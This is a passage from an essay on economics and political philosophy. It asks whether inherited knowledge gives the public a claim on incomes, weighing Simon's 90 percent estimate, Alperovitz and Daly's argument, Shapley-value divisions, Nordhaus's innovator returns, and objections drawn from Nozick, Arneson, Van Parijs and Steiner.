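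Solow's seven eighths may also be too low. In his growth model, each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before, so without better techniques people would eventually stop adding machines and output per hour would stop growing. Some of the eighth he credited to capital therefore arose only because techniques had improved.

In Solow's data, output per hour doubled while labour's share of income stayed at about two thirds, so average hourly pay also about doubled. The public was receiving a return on inherited knowledge through its wages, although no one had recognised a claim to it. In an interview with Dissent, Alperovitz and Daly say that the link between productivity and pay broke down in the 1980s. By their figures, productivity rose by about 20 percent between 2000 and 2008, while the median hourly wage rose by 3 percent. Of the $863 billion that American households gained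 in income between 2002 and 2006, $626 billion went to the richest 1 percent.

### Simon's 90 percent

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, estimated the share at 90 percent without using growth accounting. In 2000 the Boston Review asked him to comment on an essay by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs advocating a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Simon supported the idea and preferred to call the payment a "patrimony".

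Simon began with the difference in average income between rich and poor countries. It is far too large to come from differences in how hard people want to work, and land, coal and iron explain only part of it. Simon thought the main cause was "social capital", by which he meant mostly stored knowledge, including the skills of running organisations and governments. He gave the same explanation for differences within a country, where people with high incomes mostly have better access to this capital through their families and other privileged connections.

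Simon disputed the usual defence of market incomes, that competition pays everyone the value of what they add. He argued that this holds only if there are no externalities (effects on people that prices don't reflect), and that access to social capital is largely an externality. For example, a software engineer in Seattle earns more than an equally able one in Lagos because of the firms, courts, colleagues and customers around her, none of which she paid for. Simon held that the whole society owns these advantages jointly. Comparing the poorest nations with the richest, he found it hard to conclude that social capital produces "less than about 90 percent of income" in countries like the United States.

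Simon wrote that one could therefore argue for a flat income tax of 90 percent, to return the wealth to its real owners. He also offered a milder version, at 70 percent. About half the proceeds would pay for all existing government programmes, and the other half would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year, or $25,000 for a family of three. Someone with an income of $60,000 would keep $18,000 after tax and receive the $8,000 payment. By Simon's reckoning she had earned only $6,000 of her income, so even before the payment she would have three times what she had earned.

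Simon doubted that a uniform cut of this size would make people work less, because he thought people want income largely to keep up with others. He added that experiments should settle the question. His guess about motives may be right for some people, but it is weak support for a 70 percent tax, particularly since the patrimony would also make it easier to live without working.

The 90 percent is also a rough guess. In another passage, which Alperovitz and Daly quote in Dollars & Sense's *The Undeserving Rich*, Simon supposed that people who were very generous with themselves might claim to have earned as much as a fifth of their income, which would double the earned part. Still, better data give a similar figure. In 1999 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones found that output per worker was about 32 times higher in the five countries where it was highest than in the five where it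 was lowest. Differences in physical capital explained a factor of 1.8 and differences in schooling a factor of 2.2, leaving a residual factor of 8.3. A worker in a rich country who kept her equipment and schooling but had a poor country's residual would produce 88 percent less.

It is less clear that this estimate measures inherited knowledge. Knowledge is non-rival and much of it is free, so engineers in Lagos can read most of the same textbooks as engineers in Seattle, yet Nigeria is still much poorer than the United States. The gap must come largely from obstacles to using that knowledge, such as bad government, unreliable electricity and a shortage of experienced firms. Simon's broad definition of social capital covers much of this, but including institutions changes who the joint owners are. A society's working courts may belong to its own citizens, but algebra does not belong to Americans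 in particular. Simon said he would leave aside justice between nations, although his whole estimate comes from comparing them, and noted only that exporting knowledge is a relatively cheap way to raise incomes abroad.

In his reply, Van Parijs took up Simon's idea but changed its basis. He agreed that a tax on wages need not confiscate the fruits of anyone's effort, since it can be a fee that well-paid workers owe for opportunities they were lucky to get. He credited Paine with the idea of a payment that people receive simply as members of a community, regardless of their contributions or needs, and saw no reason to limit its basis to natural resources. But his premise is that opportunities are unequal and undeserved, which would be true even if no knowledge were inherited. This makes his argument for a basic income firmer, because it doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure or any other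 estimate of what past generations contributed.

### Alperovitz and Daly's argument

Gar Alperovitz, a political economist at the University of Maryland, and Lew Daly, of the think tank Demos, wanted to keep the estimate. Their argument in *Unjust Deserts* runs roughly like this:

1. People today work no harder and are no more intelligent than people were in 1870.
2. An hour of their work produces about fifteen times as much.
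3. So nearly all of the increase comes from something other than their own effort and talent, and mostly from accumulated knowledge.
4. No individual innovator was essential to this knowledge or its use.
5. The knowledge came to the living as a gift.
6. Rewards should follow contributions, and this includes the contribution of society.
7. So people should share the wealth much more equally than they do.

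The claim about effort is hard to dispute. Alperovitz and Daly cite an example from the economist Paul Romer, who observed that a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is far more productive because she can use every solution that other engineers found in between. People do spend longer at school now than in 1870, but this weakens the argument only slightly, since most of what they learn there is inherited.

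The weak point in the claim about knowledge is its use of Solow. In the interview, Alperovitz says that Solow attributed the residual to technical progress "in the broadest sense", which Alperovitz takes to mean society's cumulative knowledge and technological capacity. But Solow's phrase was broad enough to include other changes, such as a speed-up on an assembly line.

The claim that no innovator was essential rests on cases of simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day in 1876, and Antonio Meucci might have beaten both if he could have afforded to file. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to Daly, if Bill Gates had never been born, other people would have written the software, but without the knowledge that Gates built on, "we'd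 still be counting on our fingers".

This comparison is unfair to Gates because it removes one living man on one side and everything learned since basic arithmetic on the other. If we removed one dead contributor instead, such as Newton, we would still get calculus from Leibniz a few years later. If we removed all living programmers, there would be no software industry, however much knowledge we had inherited. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual innovators, living or dead, make less difference than their reputations suggest, but it is not evidence that the dead as a group matter more than the living as a group.

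Alperovitz and Daly are unusual among egalitarians in accepting that people should receive what they deserve. *Who Is Really 'Deserving'?*, an article in Dissent, describes the approach as applying the principle of desert "more rigorously" instead of rejecting it. They argue that society deserves the most because it contributed the most. This argument has the advantage of starting from a belief that many of their opponents hold, but its conclusion depends on measuring contributions, and it does not lead directly to equal shares. Daly argues that nobody deserves more of the common inheritance than anybody else, because no individual created it. But it could equally follow that nobody deserves any of it, in which case desert can't determine how to divide it and equal shares need another justification. Alperovitz and Daly ask for wealth to be shared equally "or at least more equally".

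The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded from Denison's work on growth that the control and ownership of the economy rightfully belong to society. Alperovitz and Daly quote him with approval but propose much less. They suggest a 2 percent annual tax on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of households to replace student loans with grants, along with higher taxes on inheritances, top incomes and windfall profits. By a rough estimate, the wealth tax would have raised about a twentieth of national output.

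When asked about incentives, Alperovitz says that Gates would still have built up Microsoft if the government had told him in 1980 that he could keep only $1 billion. He may well be right, but this is an argument about economic rent, much like Hobhouse's, and it would justify the tax even if Gates had used no inherited knowledge.

### Dividing ten between effort and knowledge

Daly's test of what Gates deserves is how far Gates would have got without the knowledge he inherited for free, which Daly calls "the extent of his personal contribution". Simon's comparison of rich and poor countries works the same way. This kind of test could not divide the concert takings between the pianist and the piano, and a small numerical example shows how far it overcounts.

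Suppose a woman produces 1 unit a day without any inherited knowledge and 10 units with it. Without the knowledge, output would fall by 90 percent, the share that Simon, Baumol, and Alperovitz and Daly all arrive at. But the knowledge produces nothing if nobody works, so without her effort output would fall by 100 percent. If each gets credit for the output that would be lost without it, their shares add up to 190 percent. The same test would credit all of the output to oxygen, or to the woman's parents, and critics have since attacked it for this.

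In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint product without counting anything twice. Imagine the contributors arriving one after another, credit each with what it adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Effort adds | Knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Effort first | 1 | 9 |
| Knowledge first | 10 | 0 |
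| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The shares now add up to 10. Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies a few plausible conditions, including that contributors who make the same difference get the same credit and that a contributor who never adds anything gets none.

In this version, knowledge's share can never exceed half. If knowledge raised output from 1 to 15, as in Alperovitz and Daly's figures for 1870 and today, effort's share would be 8 and knowledge's 7. If it raised output to 1,000, effort's share would still be slightly more than 500. Under Daly's test, a person's own share keeps shrinking as knowledge raises output. In their Dollars & Sense article, Alperovitz and Daly suggest that someone working a century from now may produce seven times as much as a worker today, and will have contributed an even smaller share of it. By their method, the earned share would fall from a fifteenth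 today to less than one percent, although the future worker would work just as hard.

Shapley's rule does not produce a true figure for knowledge either, because the answer depends on how one counts the contributors. If knowledge consists of nine branches, such as mathematics, metallurgy and law, and the woman produces only 1 unit unless she has all of them, then the other 9 units appear only when all ten contributors are present, so each gets 0.9 of them. Effort receives 1.9 in total and knowledge 8.1. Dividing knowledge into more indispensable branches raises its credit towards 9, the earlier 90 percent, while dividing labour into indispensable specialists shifts credit back to labour. We cannot determine from how people produce things whether to treat knowledge as one contributor or nine.

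The example shows that even if 90 percent of income would vanish without inherited knowledge, it does not follow that 90 percent is owed for it. The public could still be owed a large share. A 45 percent share of national income would pay for all of Simon's government programmes, which take 35 percent, and leave 10 percent for a patrimony.

The example also leaves open who should be paid. The 4.5 units are credited to Euclid, Watt and countless people whose names nobody recorded, so the living public can collect them only if it is these people's heir. The credit for effort goes to everyone who works, including the janitor whom Daly compares with a high-tech chief executive, and the example does not include shareholders.

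### Nothing left over for ideas

Economists have had the same trouble explaining how anyone gets paid for an idea. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a theory of growth on the fact that ideas are non-rival. Romer later gave the example of Du Pont, which could still use its secret process for making Lycra after somebody stole it.

A bakery can double its output by opening a second shop with a second oven and a second team of bakers, using the recipe it already has. Doubling the capital and labour is enough to double the bread, which is why the exponents a and 1 − a in the production function above add up to 1.

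If capital and labour are each paid their marginal product, together they receive all of output. One more unit of capital adds aY/K to output, so the owners of the K units in use receive aY. By the same reasoning, workers receive (1 − a)Y. The two payments add up to Y, which is an instance of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and nothing is left to pay whoever thought of the recipe. If the recipe were also paid its marginal product, total payments would be twice output, because 1 percent more A raises output by 1 percent. The marginal contribution of the recipe overlaps with those of capital and labour, as the 90 and the 100 percent did.

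The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), lists three assumptions that cannot all be true: doubling the physical inputs doubles output, some ideas earn an income for their owners, and no firm has any power over prices. Romer gave up the last. In his model, firms can partly exclude others from an idea, for instance with a patent, so they can charge more than their product costs to make. The extra revenue pays for the research. Even so, Romer's model economy does too little research, partly because nobody pays researchers for the help their ideas give to later researchers.

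Growth from ideas also differs from growth from adding machines. If a country doubles its capital and labour, and also doubles A, its output quadruples. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls this property increasing returns to scale and traces it to non-rivalry. Only one machinist at a time can use a new lathe, but every machinist, including those not yet born, can use a better way of cutting steel. The inheritance became so large because each generation could keep using earlier ideas in this way.

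Romer's point weakens both sides of the argument. Clark's followers can no longer say that a market economy pays everyone exactly what they add, because an economy that paid capital and labour that way would have nothing left to pay for invention. Simon was right to reject that defence. But Romer's point also makes it harder to identify who receives the public's share. Algebra raises the wages and profits of everyone who uses it, and nobody can charge for its use, which is why Simon had to propose a tax on all incomes. Ideas earn a separate income only where somebody can keep others from using them. These are mostly recent ideas, and their owners may have spent heavily to find them. A tax on the income from knowledge would therefore fall on the payments that lead to new knowledge, except where those payments exceed what the research needed.

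### The innovator's 2 percent

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, tried to estimate how large these payments are. He named the extra profits that firms make by innovating after Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who described profit as the innovator's temporary reward.

Nordhaus's method relies on what happens to prices when costs fall. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a product for $8 instead of $10. It keeps the whole gain if it can go on charging $10, but if rivals copy it at once, the price drops to $8 and buyers get the whole gain. For American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated how much profits rose when productivity grew quickly, and how much of the gain went into lower prices. He concluded that innovators keep about 7 percent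 of the gain at first, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others catch up. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2 percent of its value to society.

For example, an innovation that saves $100 million a year would bring the innovator $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second, and about $35 million in all. The saving continues, and after sixteen years it totals $1.6 billion, of which the innovator has received about 2 percent.

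The estimate is an average over a whole economy for half a century, including thousands of firms whose research earned them nothing as well as a few with enormous profits. It also relies on productivity statistics, which tend to miss the value of entirely new goods, and covers a period that ended before most of today's large internet companies had become large. But the general finding, that innovators receive only a small part of what their work is worth to others, has held up. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) compared all spending on innovation with all the growth it might explain. With research at 2.7 percent of output, growth of 1.8 percent a year and future benefits discounted at 5 percent, a dollar of research returns about $13 to society. Even allowing for delays and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use,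 they found it hard to get the average below $4.

Nordhaus's result supports the opponents of the inheritance argument more than its defenders. If 98 percent of the gains from innovation already go to people other than the innovators, mostly through lower prices, the public receives most of the benefit without claiming it. The result also counts against Alperovitz's remark that many people in today's economy receive far more than they contribute, at least as a description of innovators as a group. It is also a reason for caution, since a tax that discouraged innovation could cost the public far more than it raised.

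One reply from defenders of the public's claim is that lower prices benefit people in proportion to what they buy. A family that spends $200,000 a year gains about ten times as much from a general fall in prices as one that spends $20,000, and a person with no money to spend gains nothing. If the inheritance belongs to everyone equally, it is strange for each person's share to depend on how much they spend.

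The other reply is that Nordhaus credits an innovation with the entire saving for as long as the saving lasts. This is the removal test again, now applied in favour of the living. Alperovitz and Daly would answer that somebody else would soon have found the same thing. Gray's telephone filing reached the patent office on the same day as Bell's. In the example, the innovator collects $35 million from an idea that saves $100 million a year. If a rival would have arrived ten years later, the innovator brought the world savings of $1 billion and was underpaid. If the rival was less than about four months behind, the innovator received more than he added.

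## 1974 to 2018: the objection that the argument proves too much

An inventor whose rival was only a few months behind has a weak claim to a fortune, but hardly anyone is irreplaceable. A hospital that loses a nurse hires another, and neither nurse could do the job without germ theory, standard doses and arithmetic, which they did not discover. A novelist works in a language and a literary form that other people developed, and probably borrows a plot. If replaceability and reliance on inherited knowledge defeat a software founder's claim to her income, they seem to defeat the nurse's claim to her wage and the novelist's claim to his royalties as well. They may even defeat the public's claim to a dividend, because the public did not create the inherited knowledge either.

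Put exactly, the objection runs like this:

1. Suppose that nobody has a title to income that depends on something he or she did not make.
2. All income depends on inherited knowledge, which no living person made.
3. So no living person has a title to any income.
4. A public dividend is also income, and the people who would receive it are living.
5. So nobody has a title to the dividend.

An argument with these consequences proves too much, so a defender of the public's claim has to replace the opening supposition with something weaker. The obvious replacement is that nobody has an *exclusive* title to such income. That lets the nurse keep most of her wage, but it also lets the founder keep some of her profits, and it doesn't entitle the public to anything without a further reason.

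### The nurse's wage

Daly accepts that the argument applies to everyone. In the Dissent interview, Daly says that inherited knowledge makes us all "social debtors", and that the rich owe more because they received more. This need not make ordinary earners poorer, provided that people owe only a share of their income. Suppose the average income is $80,000, and a government takes 30 percent of all income and pays it out again in equal amounts. Everyone receives $24,000. A nurse who earns $60,000 pays $18,000 and ends up $6,000 better off, while a founder who earns $10 million pays $3 million. If the tax does not change how much people work, everyone with a below-average income gains. The nurse is taxed on her wage, but nobody has denied her title to it.

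It is harder to explain why the charge should fall on income at all. Bradley Watson of Saint Vincent College raised this problem in a hostile 2009 review of Alperovitz and Daly in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, pointing out that philosophers, artists and religious thinkers build on the work of earlier people just as businessmen do. A retired man who spends his days reading Homer draws heavily on the inheritance and earns nothing from it. If people owed in proportion to what they had received, he might owe more than a nurse on double shifts.

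Nozick had made a similar point against John Rawls, the American philosopher who proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to treat the distribution of natural talents as a common asset. If talents are a common asset, Nozick asked, why not tax people on talents they leave unused? A woman who could be a surgeon but prefers gardening would then owe what a surgeon owes, and might have to take up surgery to pay it.

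The best reply is that a charge can reasonably fall on commercial use alone. A city may let anyone walk in its park for free and still charge the ice-cream sellers. The walkers make no money from the park, and charging them would keep some of them away. But the city can do this because it owns the park, so anyone who relies on the comparison needs to show that the public owns the inherited knowledge in the same way.

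### Undeserved by one person, owed to another

Even if the founder does not deserve her millions, it does not follow that anybody else has a claim to them. Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, unintentionally illustrates this. He believes that justice consists in people getting what they deserve, and that heirs do not deserve their inheritances, because the wealth comes from their parents' contributions and not their own. He would abolish about nine-tenths of inheritance, sparing family homes, small family businesses and heirlooms. But his principle does not settle who should get the money instead. He considers giving capital to a random young person, which he calls absurd but no more absurd than the present system, or to whichever young person would use it most productively. He also likes a proposal for the government to auction off the assets of the dead.

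Mulligan also denies that all unearned income is undeserved. If he deposits $100,000 he has earned at a bank that pays him $4,000 a year, the bank lends the money to people who use it, so he has contributed something beyond his original work. This counts against Daly's suggestion that people who profit from inherited knowledge resemble a rich heir idling on his father's estate, because the nurse, unlike the heir, works for her income. Mulligan's reason for taxing heirs would still apply to whatever part of her wage comes from germ theory alone, if anyone could separate it from the part she earns by working.

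Nozick thought it was a mistake to look for deserving owners. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state, he argued that ownership depends on how people acquired their property. In his view, a distribution is just if people acquired and transferred everything properly, or corrected any violations, no matter how unequal it is or how little it reflects merit or need.

Nozick asks readers to begin with whatever distribution they consider just. A million people then pay 25 cents each to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators had a right to their quarters and chose to give them up. People who stayed at home still have everything they had before, so Nozick sees no complaint of justice they could make. To preserve the original pattern, a government would have to keep interfering with what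 people freely do. It makes no difference to the example that James Naismith, not Chamberlain, invented basketball in 1891.

Nozick also denied that whatever people use to earn things must itself be earned, "all the way down". In his view, a painter can earn the right to her painting with a talent she merely has, as long as she did not take the talent from anyone. If this is right, the founder may deserve what she makes with inherited knowledge even though she did nothing to deserve the knowledge. Nozick saw no general presumption in favour of equality. Someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door does not have to justify the choice to the other cinema's owner.

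Peter Vallentyne, an egalitarian libertarian, gives the best reply in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* (2011). He points out that Nozick assumes people begin with complete ownership of what they hold. Suppose instead that people hold wealth on condition that anything above 150 percent of the average goes to the king. The fans can still give Chamberlain their quarters, but they can pass on only the limited right they had, so the excess goes to the king even though every transfer was voluntary. The public's claim could rest on a limit of this kind, and then it would not matter whether Chamberlain deserved the money.

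### What a libertarian must leave for others

Nozick accepted one such limit, the Lockean proviso, which requires owners to leave enough and as good for others. He read it to mean that people who can no longer use what someone has claimed must not end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. If they would, the owner has to compensate them. He did not count it against an owner that latecomers have less left to claim or that a seller faces a new competitor.

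The limit applies for as long as someone owns the thing. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did not cause the drought. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because the chemicals are still plentiful and patients are no worse off than if she had never made the drug. Nozick believed that a free market would hardly ever violate the proviso, because people would be so poor without private property.

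Nozick wanted to know how much income depends on taking possession of natural resources, and he cited the economist David Friedman's estimate of at most 5 percent of American national income. Simon's figure for stored knowledge was 90 percent. The difference depends on whether we think of knowledge as something people found, like iron ore, or something they made. Nozick asked about raw materials "rather than" human actions, which puts knowledge among the things people made.

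Nozick's discussion of patents brings him closer to Alperovitz and Daly. A patent takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention, but it does take something from anyone who invents the same thing independently. Nozick thought such people should be free to use and sell their own version. On this view, Elisha Gray should have been able to sell telephones despite Bell's patent. Because people seldom try to reinvent what they know exists, Nozick suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken somebody else to make the discovery. An inventor whose rival was four months behind would get a patent of about four months. This could shrink many fortunes. The public would benefit through free use of the invention and lower prices, but nobody would owe it a dividend.

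Vallentyne thinks that Nozick's proviso is too weak. On his view, someone who fences a field could keep all of it and the value of any improvements, but would have to pay the rest of society the competitive market value of the unimproved field. This gives the public a positive basis for a claim, which the owner's not deserving the field could not provide by itself. The approach works well for land, but algebra isn't scarce and commands no rent. The founder would therefore have to pay for scarce things, such as land or radio frequencies, but not for the mathematics in her software.

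### The dead and the foreign

Alperovitz and Daly write as though society did the work in the past and could now collect its pay. Watson objects that society is not a timeless body with the rights of a person. If past society is responsible for present profits, then the claim belongs to past society, whose members are dead. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, also accuses Alperovitz and Daly of being confused about the nature of society and of rights, and of applying the idea of justice where it is at best a metaphor.

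A defender can reply that claims often outlive the people who held them. When somebody dies without a will or relatives, the law in many countries gives the estate to the state, though nobody thinks the state earned it. The public could inherit the claims of the dead in the same way. But heirs can receive only what the dead person had. Isaac Newton never had a right to charge people for using calculus, so when he died in 1727 there was no such right to inherit. He did leave the freedom to use it, but the founder, the nurse and everyone else already have that.

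Even if the public inherits knowledge, it is unclear which public does. Nozick remarked that people who believe in collective property also need a theory of how it arises, one that explains why the people living in a territory have rights over its resources that outsiders lack. Such rights are hard to justify for oil, and harder for knowledge such as algebra, which has no location.

The best reply is to accept that the claim is worldwide, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do. But that is a problem for anyone proposing a national dividend. Suppose the world has 100 people and a total income of 100, and one country has ten of the people and half the income. If each country pays out a tenth of its income to its own citizens, a person in the rich country gets 0.5 and a person elsewhere gets about 0.06. An equal worldwide payment would be 0.1, so four-fifths of the rich country's dividend should go abroad.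 Its citizens could keep more if some of their income came from courts and schools that they and their ancestors maintained, but that extra amount would be a return on national institutions, not on the knowledge of mankind.

### Payment for an unrequested benefit

Alperovitz and Daly also call inherited knowledge a gift, and Sternberg lists gifts among the things they are confused about. Someone who receives a gift may owe thanks, but not payment. If the knowledge was not a gift, Alperovitz and Daly need another reason why people who never asked for it should have to pay.

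The usual candidate is the principle of fairness, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955 and Rawls later developed. Under this principle, people who restrict their freedom by following common rules, in a venture that benefits everyone, have a right that others who benefit do the same. Suppose the farmers in a valley take turns standing guard against bandits. A farmer who is protected by the guards but refuses to take a turn treats the others unfairly.

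Nozick attacked this principle with an example in which your neighbours find a public address system. There are 364 other adults, so they post a list that assigns everyone, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories over it. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought it obvious that you do not have to give up the day. Even if you enjoyed the broadcasts, you might rather have gone without them than give up a day.

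Nozick thought the principle would remain objectionable even if your benefit slightly exceeded the cost of your day, since others might enjoy the programme far more than you do, and you might wish the group had chosen a different one. He also argued that someone may not throw books into people's houses and then demand payment, even if the books are good. He concluded that if people cannot charge for benefits they provide without agreement, they certainly cannot charge for benefits that cost them nothing, least of all those that somebody else provided. In his view, our language and institutions come from a long line of forgotten people, but this does not create "a general floating debt" that present society may collect.

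The American philosopher Richard Arneson answered Nozick in 1982 and restated his answer in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (2011). He agrees about the books, because the person throwing them could have asked for payment first and, by not asking, made them gifts. But the valley's guards cannot protect some farmers and leave out others, so they cannot practically bargain with each one beforehand. Arneson therefore limits the principle to goods that are difficult to exclude anyone from. He also requires that the scheme be fair and benefit each person more than it burdens them.

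Loudspeaker broadcasts also pass the exclusion test, so other philosophers added conditions, which Taylor (2021) sets out in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*. Rawls required people to have accepted the benefit voluntarily. George Klosko required the good to be one that everybody needs for a minimally acceptable life, such as defence or public order. Both conditions excuse people from contributing to the broadcasts, but Taylor observes that they also excuse them from contributing to roads, public parks and scientific knowledge. He proposes instead that people contribute to such optional goods in proportion to how much they benefit, so somebody who occasionally listened to the broadcasts might owe the neighbours a few minutes at the microphone.

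Arneson argues that people can have obligations they never chose. If a robbery makes a cash register spring open and the money lands in my lap, it would be wrong for me to keep it, even though I did nothing to get it. The example works because the money already belonged to someone, but whether inherited knowledge belongs to anyone is the point in dispute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can avoid the difficulty in the case of AI because developers actively take the benefits of public knowledge.

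Arneson accepts a condition that makes it hard to use the principle of fairness to claim payment for the inheritance as a whole. He agrees with A. John Simmons, a critic of the principle, that it applies only to a scheme whose members intend to cooperate, or would intend to if they understood what they were doing. Modern science may qualify, since scientists expect one another to publish and add to the common stock of knowledge, but the people who gradually developed the English language were not taking part in any such scheme.

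The other concession concerns costs. Critics ask why it is unfair to use something when your use leaves no less for others. Arneson answers that somebody has to pay for the good, so if you do not pay your share, others must pay more. He accepts that you may use the good without contributing if your contribution would benefit nobody. Calculus has already been discovered, so nothing the founder pays now can reduce the burden of discovering it. But she can reduce what living people pay to teach calculus, run libraries and do new research. The principle therefore gives her a duty to help maintain the inheritance, and the size of that duty depends on what maintenance costs, not on what the inheritance is worth to her. American spending on research and development is about 3.5 percent of output. Schools and universities cost more than that, but the total is far below 90 percent.

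Defenders of a larger claim tend to compare payments with benefits. Daly says that people fund public institutions for "pennies on the dollar compared to the value they add". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that anyone has underpaid. A starving man whose life is saved by a loaf of bread still owes the baker only the price of the loaf.

People may also have given back a good deal already. They pay for taxes and education. Some add new knowledge, and if Nordhaus is right that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value of their work, innovators have given back more than anyone. Watson says that people are always paying it forward, and that a book he writes today might make some future scholar rich. The best reply is that people give back very unequal amounts. The argument is a good defence of inventors but a poor one of people who grew rich from rising land prices or from shares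 their grandparents bought.

Nozick also argued that even if people have a duty to give something back, it does not follow that anyone may force them to. Arneson replies that every moral obligation is in principle enforceable, as long as the penalties are proportionate. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarian position seriously inadequate and accepted some compulsory taxation for common purposes. But he had returned to the libertarian framework by 2001, when he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the only morality a society should impose by force is respect for people's rights against interference. Someone who accepts this later view can still hold that a rich company ought to share its gains, but not that a government may tax it for this reason.

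### Why neighbours earn different amounts

The investor Warren Buffett, whom Alperovitz and Daly like to quote, has asked how much money he would have if he had been born in Bangladesh, or in America in 1700. He would surely have very little, so inherited knowledge and institutions account for most of the difference between him and a similar man in 1700. But they do not explain why he is richer than the people who grew up on his street in Omaha, because they inherited the same things. If everybody can draw on the inheritance equally, the differences between contemporaries must have other causes. Watson, citing James Madison, traces property rights to people's different abilities. Sternberg complains that Alperovitz and Daly massively undervalue the individual's own intellectual activity.

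One reply is that access to inherited knowledge is very unequal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who would probably have produced important inventions if they had grown up with the means to become inventors. Mulligan, who is not an egalitarian, says that the fastest runner does not deserve the medal if somebody hobbled the other runners before the start. This reply supports spending on schools, and perhaps taxing people who went to better ones, but not taxing two people differently if they had the same chances.

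A better reply is that inherited knowledge can enlarge small differences even when everyone has access to it. Suppose that without inherited knowledge Ann would produce 1 unit a day and Ben would produce 1.4, because he works longer hours. With it they produce 10 and 14. The gap has grown from 0.4 to 4, although neither person has changed. Daly relies on something like this when he says that the difference between what a chief executive and a janitor contribute is very small compared with what both owe to inherited knowledge.

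Whether Ann has a claim on Ben depends on how we divide the extra output.

| Rule | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what he or she produces | 10 | 14 |
| Knowledge gets credit for half of the extra output, and they share that half equally | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Knowledge gets credit for all of the extra output, and they share it equally | 11.8 | 12.2 |

The middle row uses Shapley's method of averaging over orders of arrival. Ben can defend the top row by saying that the knowledge was as open to Ann as to him, and that he left her no less of it. Ann can defend the lower two rows only if she and Ben own the knowledge jointly, or there is some other reason to prefer equal shares. The production figures are the same under all three rules, so they cannot show which rule to choose.

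### Writers who accept the wide conclusion

Some philosophers do not find it absurd that the nurse has no prior title to her wage. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that nobody has a moral right to pre-tax income as such, because reliable contracts, currency and property depend on government, and government depends on taxes. In their view, it makes no sense to treat the nurse's pre-tax pay as hers and then ask how much of it the state may take. If the system of laws is just, people have a full right to what they hold after tax, including both the nurse and the founder.

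Murphy and Nagel's argument resembles the inheritance argument, with government in place of knowledge, but they can reply to the same objection that laws both help to produce an income and define what it is to own one, much as the rules of football define a goal. This does not show that lawmakers may define ownership however they like. Laws also define marriage, and it does not follow that the state may assign husbands and wives. Murphy and Nagel agree that the rules must be just, and they judge this by the rules' consequences for people's welfare, freedom and responsibility. The share that earlier generations contributed to production has no special role in this test.

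Van Parijs adopts the objection as a premise by broadening the idea of an inheritance. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argued that everyone should have the largest basic income that society can sustain, on the ground that people's opportunities depend heavily on what they have been given. He counted jobs as well as gifts and bequests, because when many people want a good job and only one can have it, part of the salary is a kind of gift to the person who gets it. In his later work, he describes a basic income as a fair share of what nobody alive did anything to produce, which is spread very unequally across our incomes.

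Van Parijs can therefore justify taxing the nurse. The tax does not have to recover everything she received, since beyond some point higher rates would shrink the fund and the basic income it pays for. He also has an answer about Ben and Ann, because he wants to correct for unequal luck in capturing common advantages. The most familiar objection concerns people who choose not to work. Rawls thought that those who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves, while Van Parijs would give them a basic income like everyone else. Anyone who bases the public's claim on a duty of reciprocity will tend to side with Rawls, since the surfers take from the common stock and add nothing.

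Hillel Steiner reached an egalitarian conclusion from premises much like Nozick's. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994) he held that people fully own themselves and what they make, but that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. He treated the estates of the dead the same way. A dead person cannot exercise rights or owe duties, so in Steiner's view a will has no moral power to transfer property, and the estate becomes unowned. Whoever takes it over must pay into a global fund that benefits everyone equally.

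Steiner's fund would take nothing from the nurse's wage or the novelist's royalties while they were alive. When the novelist died, his remaining copyrights would count toward the fund, along with his house. The fund could be large. If estates change hands about once in thirty years, as Paine assumed, and a country's private wealth is five times its annual income, heirs receive wealth worth about a sixth of the country's annual income each year. The fund would lose much of this if people gave their wealth away or spent it before they died. It would also collect nothing for calculus or the English language, which were never part of anyone's estate.

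### What remains of the claim

A claim to most income needs either a debt as large as the benefit people have received or joint ownership of the knowledge. The argument about unrequested benefits rules out so large a debt, since the founder owes at most a fair share of the cost of maintaining the inheritance. The point about the dead is nearly as damaging to joint ownership, because if Newton could not have charged people for using calculus, the living public cannot collect on his behalf. A defender could still say that knowledge belongs to everyone from the start, rather than by inheritance from its discoverers, but would need an argument for this that does not rely on an analogy with land.

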